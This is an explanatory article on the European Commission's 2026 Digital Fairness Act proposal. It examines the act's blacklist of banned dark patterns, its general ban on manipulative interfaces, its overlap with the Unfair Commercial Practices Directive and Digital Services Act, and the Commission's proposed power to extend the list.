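# The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist of banned online design practices

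## What the Digital Fairness Act is and how a blacklist works in EU law

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed EU law that would rewrite the rules on unfair business conduct towards consumers. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the proposal on 11 November 2026. Two days earlier, the Euronews report *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* had said that the law would ban ten named kinds of interface design. The list of banned designs takes up one part of one annex. Before the proposal can become law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and they can change or remove any entry. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

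The designs on the list are dark patterns, meaning interfaces that deceive, pressure or steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) gives an example from the Commission's announcement, in which a shop tells visitors a product has almost sold out when it has not. This false claim can lead someone who had meant to compare prices to buy at once, even if the product itself is described accurately.

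EU law already forbids many of these design practices. A blacklist mostly changes how much an authority has to prove, because of how existing law sorts unfair practices.

### The three levels of the existing law

That law is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. It covers nearly everything a trader does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers, online or offline. A trader here is any business that deals with consumers, including a business based outside the EU that targets consumers in the EU.

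Most disputes under the directive depend on two concepts. One is the transactional decision, which is a consumer's decision to buy, pay, keep or cancel. The DFA would spell out that continuing to use a service also counts, so staying for another half hour on an app that earns money from attention would clearly be a decision that a design can distort. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a consolidation of how lawyers have come to interpret the UCPD, not as a new idea.

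Courts consider the decision of the average consumer, a notional person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". EU judges developed this standard in advertising cases before the directive existed. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the court considers the average member of that group. A similar rule protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could foresee this. The DFA would extend this protection to people in a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgment, which might include a recent bereavement.

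A court applies the directive's specific rules before its general ones. It starts with Annex I, the blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If the conduct matches an entry, the court finds it unfair without applying the remaining rules.

If no blacklist entry covers the practice, the court asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. A practice is misleading if it deceives consumers or leaves out information they need for an informed choice. It is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence (exploiting a position of power to apply pressure). In both cases, the practice must also cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not have taken otherwise, as EU Monitor summarises the condition, or be likely to do so.

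The court turns to the general clause in Article 5(2) of the directive, which covers other kinds of unfair conduct, only after the earlier tests. The authority must prove two things under this clause. First, the practice must fall short of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that one may reasonably expect of an honest trader in that field. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. The directive defines this as appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The general clause is the most laborious part of the system to use because the authority has to argue about proper standards in a trade as well as the effect on consumers.

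In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission commits to keeping the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist. The dark patterns would form a new Part III of the annex.

### What an entry on the list changes

The directive's Annex I already bans displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. Suppose an online shoe shop puts a certification scheme's badge at the foot of its pages without ever having applied to the scheme. The authority can prove its case with a screenshot of the badge and the scheme's confirmation that it did not authorise the shop. It does not matter how large the badge was or whether any customer noticed it.

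Without that entry in the annex, the authority would have to bring the case as a misleading practice. Proving that the badge was false would still be easy, but the authority would also have to show that it was likely to change what the average consumer did, for instance by leading them to buy from this shop instead of a competitor. The shop could respond that the badge was small and far down the page, that hardly anyone in the country has heard of the scheme, or that a reasonably observant buyer goes by price and reviews.

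Under the directive, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", so a court can rely on its own judgement of how people typically react. The authority does not need a survey or a customer who was actually deceived. However, the authority still has to argue its case, the shop can contest it on appeal, and courts in two countries can disagree about the same badge.

The extra step is probably not very hard for a forged badge, but it should be harder for the many dark patterns that contain no false statement. If a site shows "Accept" as a large coloured button and "No thanks" in pale grey beneath it, everything on the screen is true. The case then depends entirely on how the design affects a consumer who is, by legal definition, reasonably observant. This helps a trader argue that anybody paying attention would have seen the grey text, a defence that a blacklist entry removes.

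A blacklist also catches traders whose design did no harm. A shop would lose even if it could prove that its badge had misled nobody. The EU legislature accepted this in 2005 for the sake of legal certainty, the directive's stated reason for having a list. That certainty also helps traders somewhat, since they can check a design against the list before they launch it.

Traders and authorities can still dispute whether a practice fits the wording of an entry, for example whether a badge is a "trust mark" or a message is the kind of claim the entry describes. If a trader alters a design until it falls just outside that wording, the authority has to use the levels of the law that take longer to apply.

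National authorities cannot fill such a gap themselves. Under Article 5(5) of the directive, the same list applies in every member state and can be changed only by revising the directive. That process is very slow for interface design, which a company can change overnight. The DFA would therefore let the Commission extend the dark patterns part of the list by delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under a power that a law gives it.

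### What the Digital Services Act already forbids

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, deals specifically with manipulative interfaces. Under this article, an online platform may not build or run an interface that deceives or manipulates the people using it, or that materially undermines their free and informed choices in some other way.

This ban on dark patterns has two large limits. The first is that it binds only online platforms, which are services that store material for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. An airline that sells its own seats on its website is not an online platform, and neither is a gym with a sign-up page.

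The other limit is in Article 25(2), which exempts from the ban any practice covered by the UCPD or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Since the UCPD covers almost everything that traders do to sell to consumers, this exemption removes most of the designs that cost people money, even on the largest platforms. For example, the UCPD covers a marketplace that manoeuvres a shopper into paying for delivery insurance, and the GDPR covers a consent banner that steers people into letting a site track them. It is unclear how much is left for Article 25. One fairly clear case would be a marketplace that manipulates the businesses selling on it, because they are users of the platform but not consumers.

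The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this as a gap that legislators deliberately left in the DSA and that the DFA's general ban on manipulative interfaces would close for every trader with an online interface. "Gap" may be slightly too strong, because the UCPD already applied to the airline and the gym. But neither faced a rule specifically about interfaces, so an authority had to fit each design into categories that legislators wrote in 2005 with advertisements and salespeople in mind.

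### From a directive to a regulation

The DFA would also change the legal form of the rules from a directive to a regulation. A directive requires each member state to achieve a certain result through its own law. A Spanish authority that acts against a misleading website today therefore enforces a Spanish statute based on the UCPD. A regulation is itself law in every member state and needs no national statute to take effect.

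This would probably not make a great difference to how strict the rules are from country to country, because the UCPD is already a maximum harmonisation measure, which means member states may not set stricter rules outside a few fields such as financial services and property. The remaining differences come from the 27 national versions and from authorities and courts that interpret them differently. The Commission expects a single text to narrow those differences.

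The Commission's second reason, given in the explanatory memorandum, is that directly applicable law is a legal precondition for moving the enforcement of certain cases to EU level, which it proposes in a separate regulation published on the same day. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this the more important reason, and that seems right. Better guidance might have partly achieved a common text, but the Commission cannot enforce 27 national statutes itself.

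Because the regulation would replace the UCPD entirely, it would also cover shops, doorstep sellers and printed advertisements. Sibony and colleagues therefore call the title a misnomer and suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. They also object that the Commission could update only the blacklist's digital entries, so adding a new unfair practice from physical shops would still require legislation.

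### How the proposal came about

The Commission prepared for the Act with its Fitness Check of October 2024, which evaluated three consumer laws over the years 2017 to 2023: the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the directive on unfair contract terms. The Commission concluded that the laws were still relevant and necessary but had gaps and left consumers and businesses unsure of the rules. *Digital Fairness Act*, a page by the European Parliament's research service, describes the result more critically, as laws that had only partially achieved their objectives. It lists insufficient enforcement and legal uncertainty among the causes. A blacklist directly addresses the uncertainty. It helps with enforcement only to the extent that it makes cases cheaper to bring, and it does not help authorities that have no staff to bring them.

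A public consultation followed, running from 17 July to 24 October 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Consumer organisations asked for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for new ones. In December, Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported that the Commission's summary showed broad support for binding rules, particularly on dark patterns and addictive design. Participation was voluntary, so the results reflect the views of those who responded more than those of Europeans in general.

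The Commission announced a Digital Fairness Act for 2026 in its 2030 Consumer Agenda of November 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025). Parliament had been asking for legislation since its December 2023 resolution on addictive design.

### How common dark patterns are, and what they cost

The best-known figure on the prevalence of dark patterns comes from a behavioural study that the Commission published in 2022. Researchers acting as mystery shoppers checked 75 popular websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the designs are common, but it doesn't measure harm, because a site with one mildly annoying prompt counts the same as a site with a fake countdown. The study also defined dark patterns much more broadly than any list of outright bans could.

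In its Fitness Check, the Commission estimated that online problems cause consumers at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year. In its 2025 call for evidence, it said this figure probably understates the severity of the problem because it leaves out lost time and non-financial harm, such as damage to mental health. The figure also covers online consumer problems in general, including dark patterns.

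The newer figure, from the impact assessment that accompanies the proposal, is a forecast that the new rules could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that this includes the value of lost time, which helps explain why the forecast exceeds the Commission's earlier estimate of total harm. EUbusiness gives the figure as "up to" €13.7 billion, so it is better read as a maximum than as a central estimate. It comes to about €30 a year for each of the EU's 450 million consumers and covers the whole package, including the blacklist and the rules on subscriptions, ticket prices, virtual currencies and influencers.

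## What is on the list

Article 10(2) of the DFA would ban the dark patterns listed in Part III of Annex I in all circumstances. The Commission's announcement and the news reports describe a few of these practices in everyday words, but only the annex gives the exact wording, which a trader would need to check a design.

Those descriptions show that the DFA would act against false claims that a product has almost sold out, fake notifications, and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. However, the act's general ban on manipulative interfaces or its chapter of separate duties may cover some of these, so each may not have its own entry on the list. Pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups are plausible entries because EU law already deals with both, but neither these nor the remaining entries have been confirmed. General catalogues of dark patterns are a poor guide to the remaining entries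 because they include many designs too mild to ban outright.

| Practice | A screen that shows it | Closest existing EU rule | Place in the DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False low-stock claim | "Only 5 left" above a jacket, when the warehouse holds 400 | UCPD ban on misleading actions; points 7 and 18 of the UCPD blacklist come close | The Commission's own example of a banned dark pattern; probably an entry |
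| Fake notification | A red badge announces a new message, but the inbox is empty | UCPD ban on misleading actions | Euronews mentions it in its summary of the leak; probably an entry |
| Pre-ticked add-on | A checkout page opens with the box for €12 insurance already ticked | Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive | Unconfirmed as an entry |
| Nagging pop-up | A music app offers its paid plan at every launch, although the user has always refused | Point 26 of the UCPD blacklist; Article 25(3) DSA for online platforms | Unconfirmed as an entry |
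| Free trial that becomes a paid subscription | A fitness app charges €79 on the eighth day without asking again | Consumer Rights Directive duties on price information and payment buttons | A rule on reminders and confirmation, probably in a separate article |

### False stock claims and fake notifications

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave a shop's false claim that only five items are left as an example of a dark pattern (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Point 7 of the existing blacklist bans falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, to rush the consumer into a decision. This covers a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero, but not "only 5 left", which is a claim about quantity and sets no deadline.

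Point 18 covers materially inaccurate information about "the possibility of finding the product". It applies only if the trader intends to get the consumer to buy on worse terms than the market normally offers, so a shop that invents a shortage but charges the usual price can argue that the point does not apply.

An authority would therefore probably rely on the UCPD's ban on misleading actions, which covers false information about a product's availability. It should not be very difficult to show that the false number was likely to affect the average consumer, since it is hard to see why else a shop would display it. A blacklist entry would thus save only a little work, and the authority would still need the shop's stock records to prove that the number was false.

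Blacklisting fake notifications could bring a larger benefit. Euronews mentions them in its summary of the leaked draft but doesn't define them. The clearest example is a badge for a message nobody sent, but the term might also cover a pop-up falsely reporting another customer's purchase.

The badge is not usually used to sell anything, so under the UCPD the trader can reply that opening an app is not a transactional decision. The DFA's express mention of continued use would weaken this defence, and a blacklist entry would make it irrelevant.

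It is not entirely clear where the DFA would deal with notifications. Ströbele Romero lists misleading push notifications among the addictive features that users could switch off, along with endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. It would be odd for the same law to ban a design and also require an off switch for it. The blacklist may cover notifications about events that never happened, while the off switch covers those that have some basis but exaggerate their importance. If the text left this boundary vague, traders could easily argue that their notifications only needed an off switch.

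### Pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups

A blacklist entry on pre-ticked add-ons would forbid very little that is lawful now. Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, the 2011 law on consumer contracts, already requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader relied on a box that the consumer had to untick, the consumer can claim the extra money back. EUbusiness, reporting on a coordinated check of online shops, also describes adding items without the consumer's consent as illegal.

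The status of repeated pop-ups is less settled. Point 26 of the UCPD blacklist bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media". The 2005 wording was aimed at callers and senders who reach people at home. A lawyer could argue that a pop-up inside an app is also a solicitation by remote media, and a trader could answer that the user chose to open the app.

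Article 25(3) of the DSA describes the practice more exactly. It lets the Commission issue guidelines on how the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies to three designs in particular:

- giving more prominence to certain choices when asking the user for a decision;
- asking again for a choice that the user has already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with the user's experience;
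- making a service harder to leave than to join.

Guidelines are much weaker than a blacklist because they can explain the ban in Article 25 of the DSA but not widen it. A music app's offers of its own paid plan are a commercial practice under the UCPD, so Article 25 would probably not cover them even if the app counted as a platform.

The same three designs appear in Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers financial services sold at a distance and requires member states to adopt measures against at least one of them. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment summary provides for removing Article 16e and moving its content into the DFA's general rule on interfaces. This suggests that the Commission wants to address repeated pop-ups at least partly through the general ban, under which their likely effect on consumers can still be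 disputed. The blacklist could still include the worst cases, such as a prompt that returns after a clear refusal.

### Is the free-trial rule an entry or an article?

Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments on the proposal, describe a rule under which consumers would receive a reminder when a free trial ends and would enter a paid contract only if they then expressly confirmed it. The rule would not apply to trials that cost a token euro.

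The free-trial rule looks like a separate article. A blacklist entry describes conduct that a trader must avoid, whereas this rule requires the trader to send a reminder and obtain a confirmation, and determines when a contract exists. Euronews' report is unclear on this, because its headline is about ten blacklisted designs but its sentence on free trials concerns what the DFA as a whole would ban. The draft could also contain both an article that sets out the duties and a blacklist entry that bans the deceptive version.

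The difference may be small for an authority bringing a case. Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal would make any breach of the digital fairness obligations in Chapter III unfair in itself. If the free-trial rule is in that chapter, as seems likely, the authority would only have to prove that the trader sent no reminder or obtained no confirmation.

The Commission could add or modify blacklisted dark patterns by delegated act, but changing the free-trial article would normally require new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

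### The leaked draft and the published text

The number ten comes from Euronews' report on the leaked draft, and the published list may be longer or shorter. A complete rewrite of the list is unlikely because the proposal came only two days after the report, though the leaked draft may already have been weeks old by then.

The Commission narrowed other parts of its plans before publication. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but that the proposal's article on advertising does not. The Commission may have trimmed the blacklist too.

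The leaked draft can be compared with the published proposal only on the two practices in Euronews' summary. The proposal still targets free trials that become paid subscriptions. It also still targets notifications, but Ströbele Romero lists misleading notifications among the features that users can switch off. That could mean the Commission softened the rule after the leak, or that the draft already contained two rules on notifications. This is not enough evidence to say that any entry was added, dropped or reworded.

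### How much of this is new law

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the technology industry, told the Commission that a DFA would merely duplicate existing rules. It named manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps among the problems that EU law already addresses. For the practices in the table, the association is largely right about what traders may do. A shop that invents a shortage or adds insurance without consent already breaks the law.

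The free-trial rule is the clear exception. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must state the price and duration of a subscription before the consumer orders, and must label the order button to make the obligation to pay clear. A trader who does this at sign-up does not have to ask again when the trial ends. The DFA would require the consumer to decide a second time, so even a business that already complies with the directive would have to change how it operates if it relies on automatic conversion.

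*Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from SVR Verbraucherfragen, Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, made much the same distinction before the proposal appeared. It listed subscription models among the subjects where consumers needed protection, and dark patterns among those where the existing rules needed simplifying.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission earlier found that the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers only a limited number of dark patterns, and that no entry refers specifically to digital interfaces. Adding false stock claims, which are already illegal, to the list would make them somewhat easier to act against.

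Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers pre-ticked boxes, binds traders only through national law. If the DFA, as a regulation, also banned pre-ticked add-ons, the main change would be that the Commission could take on the largest cross-border cases itself.

The overlap with the DSA is harder to sort out, because each law would give priority to the other. Busch and colleagues report that the DFA is meant to give way to acts such as the DSA where the rules overlap. But Article 25(2) of the DSA exempts practices covered by the UCPD from its ban, and under the European Commission's proposal, references to the UCPD would count as references to the DFA. The most natural reading is that the DSA's ban would exclude whatever the DFA covers, so the two would not overlap on this point. A blacklisted design aimed at consumers would then fall under the DFA, even on a very large marketplace.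 Parliament and Council could avoid long disputes by stating this in the text.

### Sorting the practices by how they work

**False facts.** False stock claims and fake notifications work because people believe them. Someone who is told that only five jackets remain acts sensibly by hurrying, and reading the screen more closely would not help, because the true number is not shown. Proving these cases depends on the trader's internal data, because a screenshot of "Only 5 left" looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

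Some practices steer people without saying anything false. A pre-ticked box for insurance can show the correct price and still rely on people leaving default settings alone. A repeated pop-up can describe a paid plan accurately while making it more tiresome to refuse than to accept. A screenshot or recording will often prove what the trader did, but writing a rule that separates nagging from an ordinary reminder is harder. A blacklist entry could set a maximum number of prompts or a waiting period after a refusal, but traders could then prompt people as often as the rule allowed.

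**Charges that are hard to escape.** A consumer may start a free trial by choice and with accurate information, then be charged later because doing nothing counts as agreement. By then, they may have forgotten the date or stopped using the service. No single screen has to be deceptive, so an authority has to look at the whole sequence from sign-up to payment. Under the proposed confirmation rule, a consumer who forgot about the trial would owe nothing.

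## The general ban behind the list and the power to extend it

Article 10(1) of the DFA bans manipulative interfaces in general terms, so a trader could avoid every blacklisted design and still break the law. Article 10(2) adds the blacklist, and Article 10(3) lets the Commission extend it. Much of the early disagreement about the drafting is over whether designers can follow the general wording, and whether the Commission should be able to turn parts of it into outright bans by itself.

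### What Article 10(1) forbids

Traders may not design, organise or operate an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The three verbs cover more than how a screen looks. "Organise" could cover the order of steps in a checkout, and "operate" could cover what a trader changes while the service is running, such as which customers see a prompt and when.

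The word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour. If so, an authority would always have to show a likely effect on what people buy, pay for or keep using. One could also read the sentence as banning manipulation even when it has no economic effect. The first reading seems more natural because the rest of the act carries over the UCPD's concepts.

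The ban's wording closely follows Article 25(1) of the DSA, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, though the two bans differ in several ways.

| | Article 25 DSA | Article 10 DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | Every trader with an online interface |
| Whom it protects | All users of the platform, including businesses | Consumers |
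| What the interface must do | Deceive, manipulate, or otherwise distort or impair decisions | Be likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort behaviour |
| What is at stake | Free and informed decisions of any kind | Economic behaviour |
| Outright bans | None, though the Commission may issue guidelines | The blacklist in Part III of Annex I |

The first row makes the largest difference. Article 10 would cover a hotel chain's booking page, as well as a small marketplace that the DSA exempts because it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. An authority could also rely on the word "likely" to act soon after a redesign, before it could show that anyone had lost money.

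In other respects the DFA's ban is narrower than Article 25 of the DSA. If a social network hides the button for reporting illegal posts, a user who has received a threat may give up looking for it. That user has not bought, paid for or cancelled anything, so the case would fit Article 25 much better. Tracking banners are harder to place. Someone who gives in to one has arguably paid with personal data, but it is uncertain whether a court would call this economic behaviour.

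### An unlisted design: the late free option

Suppose an online grocer offers express delivery for €6.90 and free next-day delivery. The express option appears as soon as the page loads. The free one appears four seconds later, after a spinning wheel, and by then many customers have tapped the only button they could see. Both prices are correct, no box is pre-ticked and nobody has to refuse anything twice. Suppose also that no entry on the blacklist covers this design.

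An authority would first have to establish what causes the delay. A screen recording would not show this, and the grocer may blame its courier's slow server. The page's code would show whether someone had set a timer. Article 10(1) does not seem to require intention, because it refers to what an interface is likely to do, but it would be much easier to persuade a court that a deliberate timer is manipulative than that a slow server is.

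The authority would then have to show the likely effect on consumers. It could argue that the page deceives people, because for four seconds delivery appears to cost €6.90, or that the delay appreciably impairs an informed choice and so leads people to pay for something they would have declined. The grocer's own experiments would be the best evidence. If 20% of customers chose express when both options appeared together, and 35% did so when the free option appeared late, the grocer would struggle to find an innocent explanation. Without such figures, the authority could still rely on general reasoning about how people use a checkout page.

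The grocer's obvious defence is that the free option was visible before anyone had to pay, and that a reasonably observant shopper would have seen it. Article 10(1) refers only to "consumers", but courts would probably still apply the usual average-consumer standard. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist that the umbrella group of European consumer organisations wrote before the text existed, recommended redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. That change would weaken the grocer's defence considerably, because courts could less easily expect constant attention from a tired person shopping on a phone.

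The authority would not have to find a customer who chose express by mistake. It also would not have to show that the grocer fell short of the standards of its trade, which the UCPD's general clause requires.

### What Article 5(4)(c) adds

Under Article 5(4)(c), the authority would not need to consider the standards of the trade. The provision would treat breaches of Chapter III, which includes Article 10, like misleading and aggressive practices, which are unfair without any need to apply the general clause.

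How much work this saves depends on the obligation. If a trader leaves out a disclosure that Chapter III requires, the omission is enough to establish a breach. Under Article 10(1), the authority still has to prove a likely effect on consumers, because that effect is part of the breach. The delivery page would become unfair in itself only after the authority had won the argument about the four seconds.

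The provision also matters to individual customers because, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, it connects the new obligations to the remedies for unfair practices. Since 2022, the UCPD has required member states to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. A customer who paid €6.90 for express delivery could therefore, in principle, ask for the money back, though few people would go to court over that amount.

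### The anti-circumvention rule in Article 29

Article 29 targets traders who formally comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III. It resembles a provision of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest platforms, which also mentions interface design as a way of evading obligations. The DFA would extend this kind of ban from a handful of very large companies to every trader.

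Article 17 would require an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. A video app might provide the switch but turn autoplay back on with every update. Without Article 29, the app's owner could reply that the switch works and that Article 17 sets no minimum time for a setting to last. Under Article 29, the authority could treat the resetting itself as the breach.

It is less clear whether the rule would help against near-copies of blacklisted designs. A trader who changes a design until it no longer matches an entry has, strictly speaking, complied with that entry, and so may not have undermined compliance. If courts applied Article 29 to anything similar to a listed design, traders could no longer rely on the wording of the list. Courts would more likely reserve Article 29 for traders who fulfil positive duties only in form, and judge near-copies under Article 10(1).

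Mozilla (2025), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked for this kind of rule during the consultation, a year before the text existed. It also wanted platforms to bear the burden of proving that their designs were fair.

### Can designers follow the general ban?

On the day the DFA was published, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised it for adding bureaucracy, and called for clear EU rules and firmer enforcement of existing laws. The criticism concerns the whole act but applies most readily to Article 10(1), which gives designers no measurable criteria.

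The words "deceive", "manipulate" and "materially distort" are indeed vague. In the grocer's case, a jump in express orders after the redesign looks like evidence of manipulation. But a better photograph of a jacket also raises sales, and hardly anyone would call that unlawful. The designer has to decide whether people are buying more because they are better persuaded or because the interface has interfered with their choice, and the wording provides no clear test for telling the difference.

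The Commission borrowed the DSA's wording, so lawyers don't have another formula to compare, but that wording may not be clear. The DSA's ban leaves out most consumer cases, so courts have few chances to explain what the wording means for an ordinary checkout page.

*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, which the Brussels think tank CERRE published in February 2026, before the DFA's text existed, argued that the act needed to balance competitiveness, a high level of consumer protection and a genuine digital single market. The first two aims conflict in Article 10(1). More precise wording would reduce companies' need for legal advice, but it would leave consumers unprotected against designs the drafters had not foreseen.

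Defenders of the general ban can reply that traders have worked with broad standards since 2005. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum cites the Fitness Check's conclusion that the "principle-based architecture" of consumer law delivered the certainty that a diverse market needs. But the same evaluation found legal uncertainties that significantly affect businesses, so it supports Bitkom's case almost as well as the Commission's. A better reply is that the blacklist would settle whether the most familiar designs are legal. The traders left with a difficult judgement would mostly be those trying new designs, and many of them run experiments that show how customers respond.

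Some of the industry's other objections fit poorly with the complaint about vagueness. CCIA Europe (2025), an association of technology companies, told the consultation that the EU should clarify existing rules and enforce them consistently against dark patterns instead of adding duplicates. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from another Brussels think tank, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok also argued that existing law already addressed these harms. These arguments predate the text. If the companies were right, a lawful interface should need few changes, however broadly Article 10(1) is worded. They could still fairly object to having two authorities examine the same interface under two laws.

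Consumer advocates also want more clarity on that point. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the general ban but wants its relationship with consumer law and the DSA clarified. The law professor Christoph Busch is less concerned. In statements collected by Science Media Center Germany, he says his first impression is that the new rules fit well into the existing legal framework. He was judging the act as a whole, two days after publication.

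Businesses would also have little time to adapt. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that would require redesign across the consumer internet. The negotiations would give companies some warning, and the introduction to the German expert statements cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030. But a company cannot safely redesign a checkout around wording that Parliament and Council may still change.

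### Can traders design around the list?

Domínguez de Olazábal says the published proposal has ten entries, as the leaked draft did. The named examples include repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse, so the list would cover at least some nagging pop-ups.

Any list of this kind encourages companies to change a banned design just enough to avoid the ban. For example, if an entry bans notifications about messages that nobody sent, an app can have an automated account send every inactive user a real message. The notification would then be accurate but serve the same purpose. To act against it, an authority would have to rely on Article 10(1) and prove the practice's likely effect.

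In May 2026, before the text was published, DSA Observatory, an academic research project on EU platform law, argued that the DFA should address the root cause of unfair design rather than "isolated symptoms". It proposed widening the definition of commercial practices to cover every online influence and interaction, and replacing "professional diligence" in the general clause with "digital professional diligence". In its checklist, BEUC similarly asked for fairness by design and by default to become part of professional diligence.

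These proposals would have changed the standard for a trader's conduct as a whole. The Commission instead carried over the substance of the general clause and added a separate ban that applies only to interfaces. For the delivery page, the result might well be the same. The results would differ where a trader manipulates people by means other than an interface, for example by using data about someone's debts to time a sales call. Article 10 would not cover the call, so an authority would have to use the rules that come from the UCPD.

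The DSA Observatory's policy brief (2026) recommended blacklisting a number of unacceptable manipulative, deceptive and addictive practices, so the academics were not against having a list. The day before the proposal was published, BEUC supported it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* and expected it to bring "clearer guardrails". Domínguez de Olazábal, who had the published text, explains why even an incomplete list is worth having: existing law often prohibited these designs already, but they spread anyway, and making regulators prove unfairness through complex assessments did little to protect people. Traders can evade a list, but under a general standard alone they can keep a profitable design running for years while the authority prepares its case. Article 10's combination of a list and a general standard seems better than either alone.

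The EDRi adviser more sharply criticises the Commission for being willing to ban some designs outright but mostly giving users an off switch for addictive ones. The Commission's impact assessment considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the option partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to the features. These respondents already wanted regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public would choose.

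Autoplay might be manipulative in a particular app even if users can switch it off, and it is unclear whether the general ban in Article 10(1) would then apply. The app's owner could argue that Article 17 deals with autoplay specifically and so excludes the general ban, while an authority could argue that both apply. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that an off switch is no defence for manipulation. One sentence in Article 17 could do this. Without it, the general ban might be least effective against some of the designs that hold people's attention longest.

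### May the Commission add outright bans?

Article 10(3) would give the Commission the power to extend the list, a kind of power that Parliament and Council have so far kept for themselves. They have extended the UCPD's blacklist only twice since 2005, in laws adopted in 2019 and 2024.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to let the Commission supplement or amend the law's non-essential elements, but reserves the essential elements for the legislature. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Parliament and Council can also reserve the right to revoke the power or to block an individual delegated act, usually within two months, which can be extended.

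The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute about whether new outright bans count as essential. The Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2012 judgment on sea border patrols, holding that political choices belong to the legislature where they require weighing conflicting interests, or where the measure could interfere seriously with fundamental rights. A rule about checkout pages is much less intrusive than a power to stop and search ships, but an outright ban still requires weighing traders' freedom to run a business against consumer protection.

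The Commission's best reply is that the legislature would already have made that decision in Article 10(1). If Parliament and Council ban manipulative interfaces in general, an entry on delayed delivery options only applies their policy to a particular case. But the entry would also take away the grocer's defence that its customers noticed the free option, and so prohibit even harmless versions of the design, which the legislature had left lawful.

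The EU was more cautious in the AI Act. That law lets the Commission use delegated acts to extend the list of high-risk uses, which carry additional duties, but adding to the list of prohibited practices requires legislation. Opponents of the DFA's approach can point to this difference, though it does not make the approach unlawful, since lawmakers may delegate less than the treaty allows.

The power would probably survive a legal challenge if Parliament and the Council limited it properly. They could allow a new entry only where evidence shows that a design usually breaches Article 10(1), and require the Commission to define the design narrowly. An unlimited power to add whatever the Commission considers unfair would be much easier to challenge. A challenge could also come late, because a trader accused under a new entry could argue in a national court that the entry was invalid. If the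 court agreed, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. An authority that had relied on the entry to get a quick ban might then wait a long time to find out whether the entry was lawful.

### Offline practices

Sibony and colleagues welcome the delegated power and want to widen it. The proposal would let the Commission update the dark patterns under Article 10 and the addictive features under Article 17. Sibony and colleagues would move the power to Article 5, so that the Commission could update all of Annex I, including practices in physical shops and on the doorstep.

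Their main argument is technological neutrality, meaning that the same conduct should face the same rule wherever it happens. CCIA Europe also asked for neutrality between technologies and sales channels before the text existed, but as part of a case against adding duplicate rules. Equal treatment does not settle how much power the Commission should have, since the legislature could achieve it just as well by making every change itself.

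One reason to keep the power narrow is that doorstep sales techniques develop more slowly than websites, so the case for avoiding full legislation is weaker offline. A power over the whole annex would also make the Article 290 problem harder, because the Commission could write outright bans for nearly every kind of selling to consumers.

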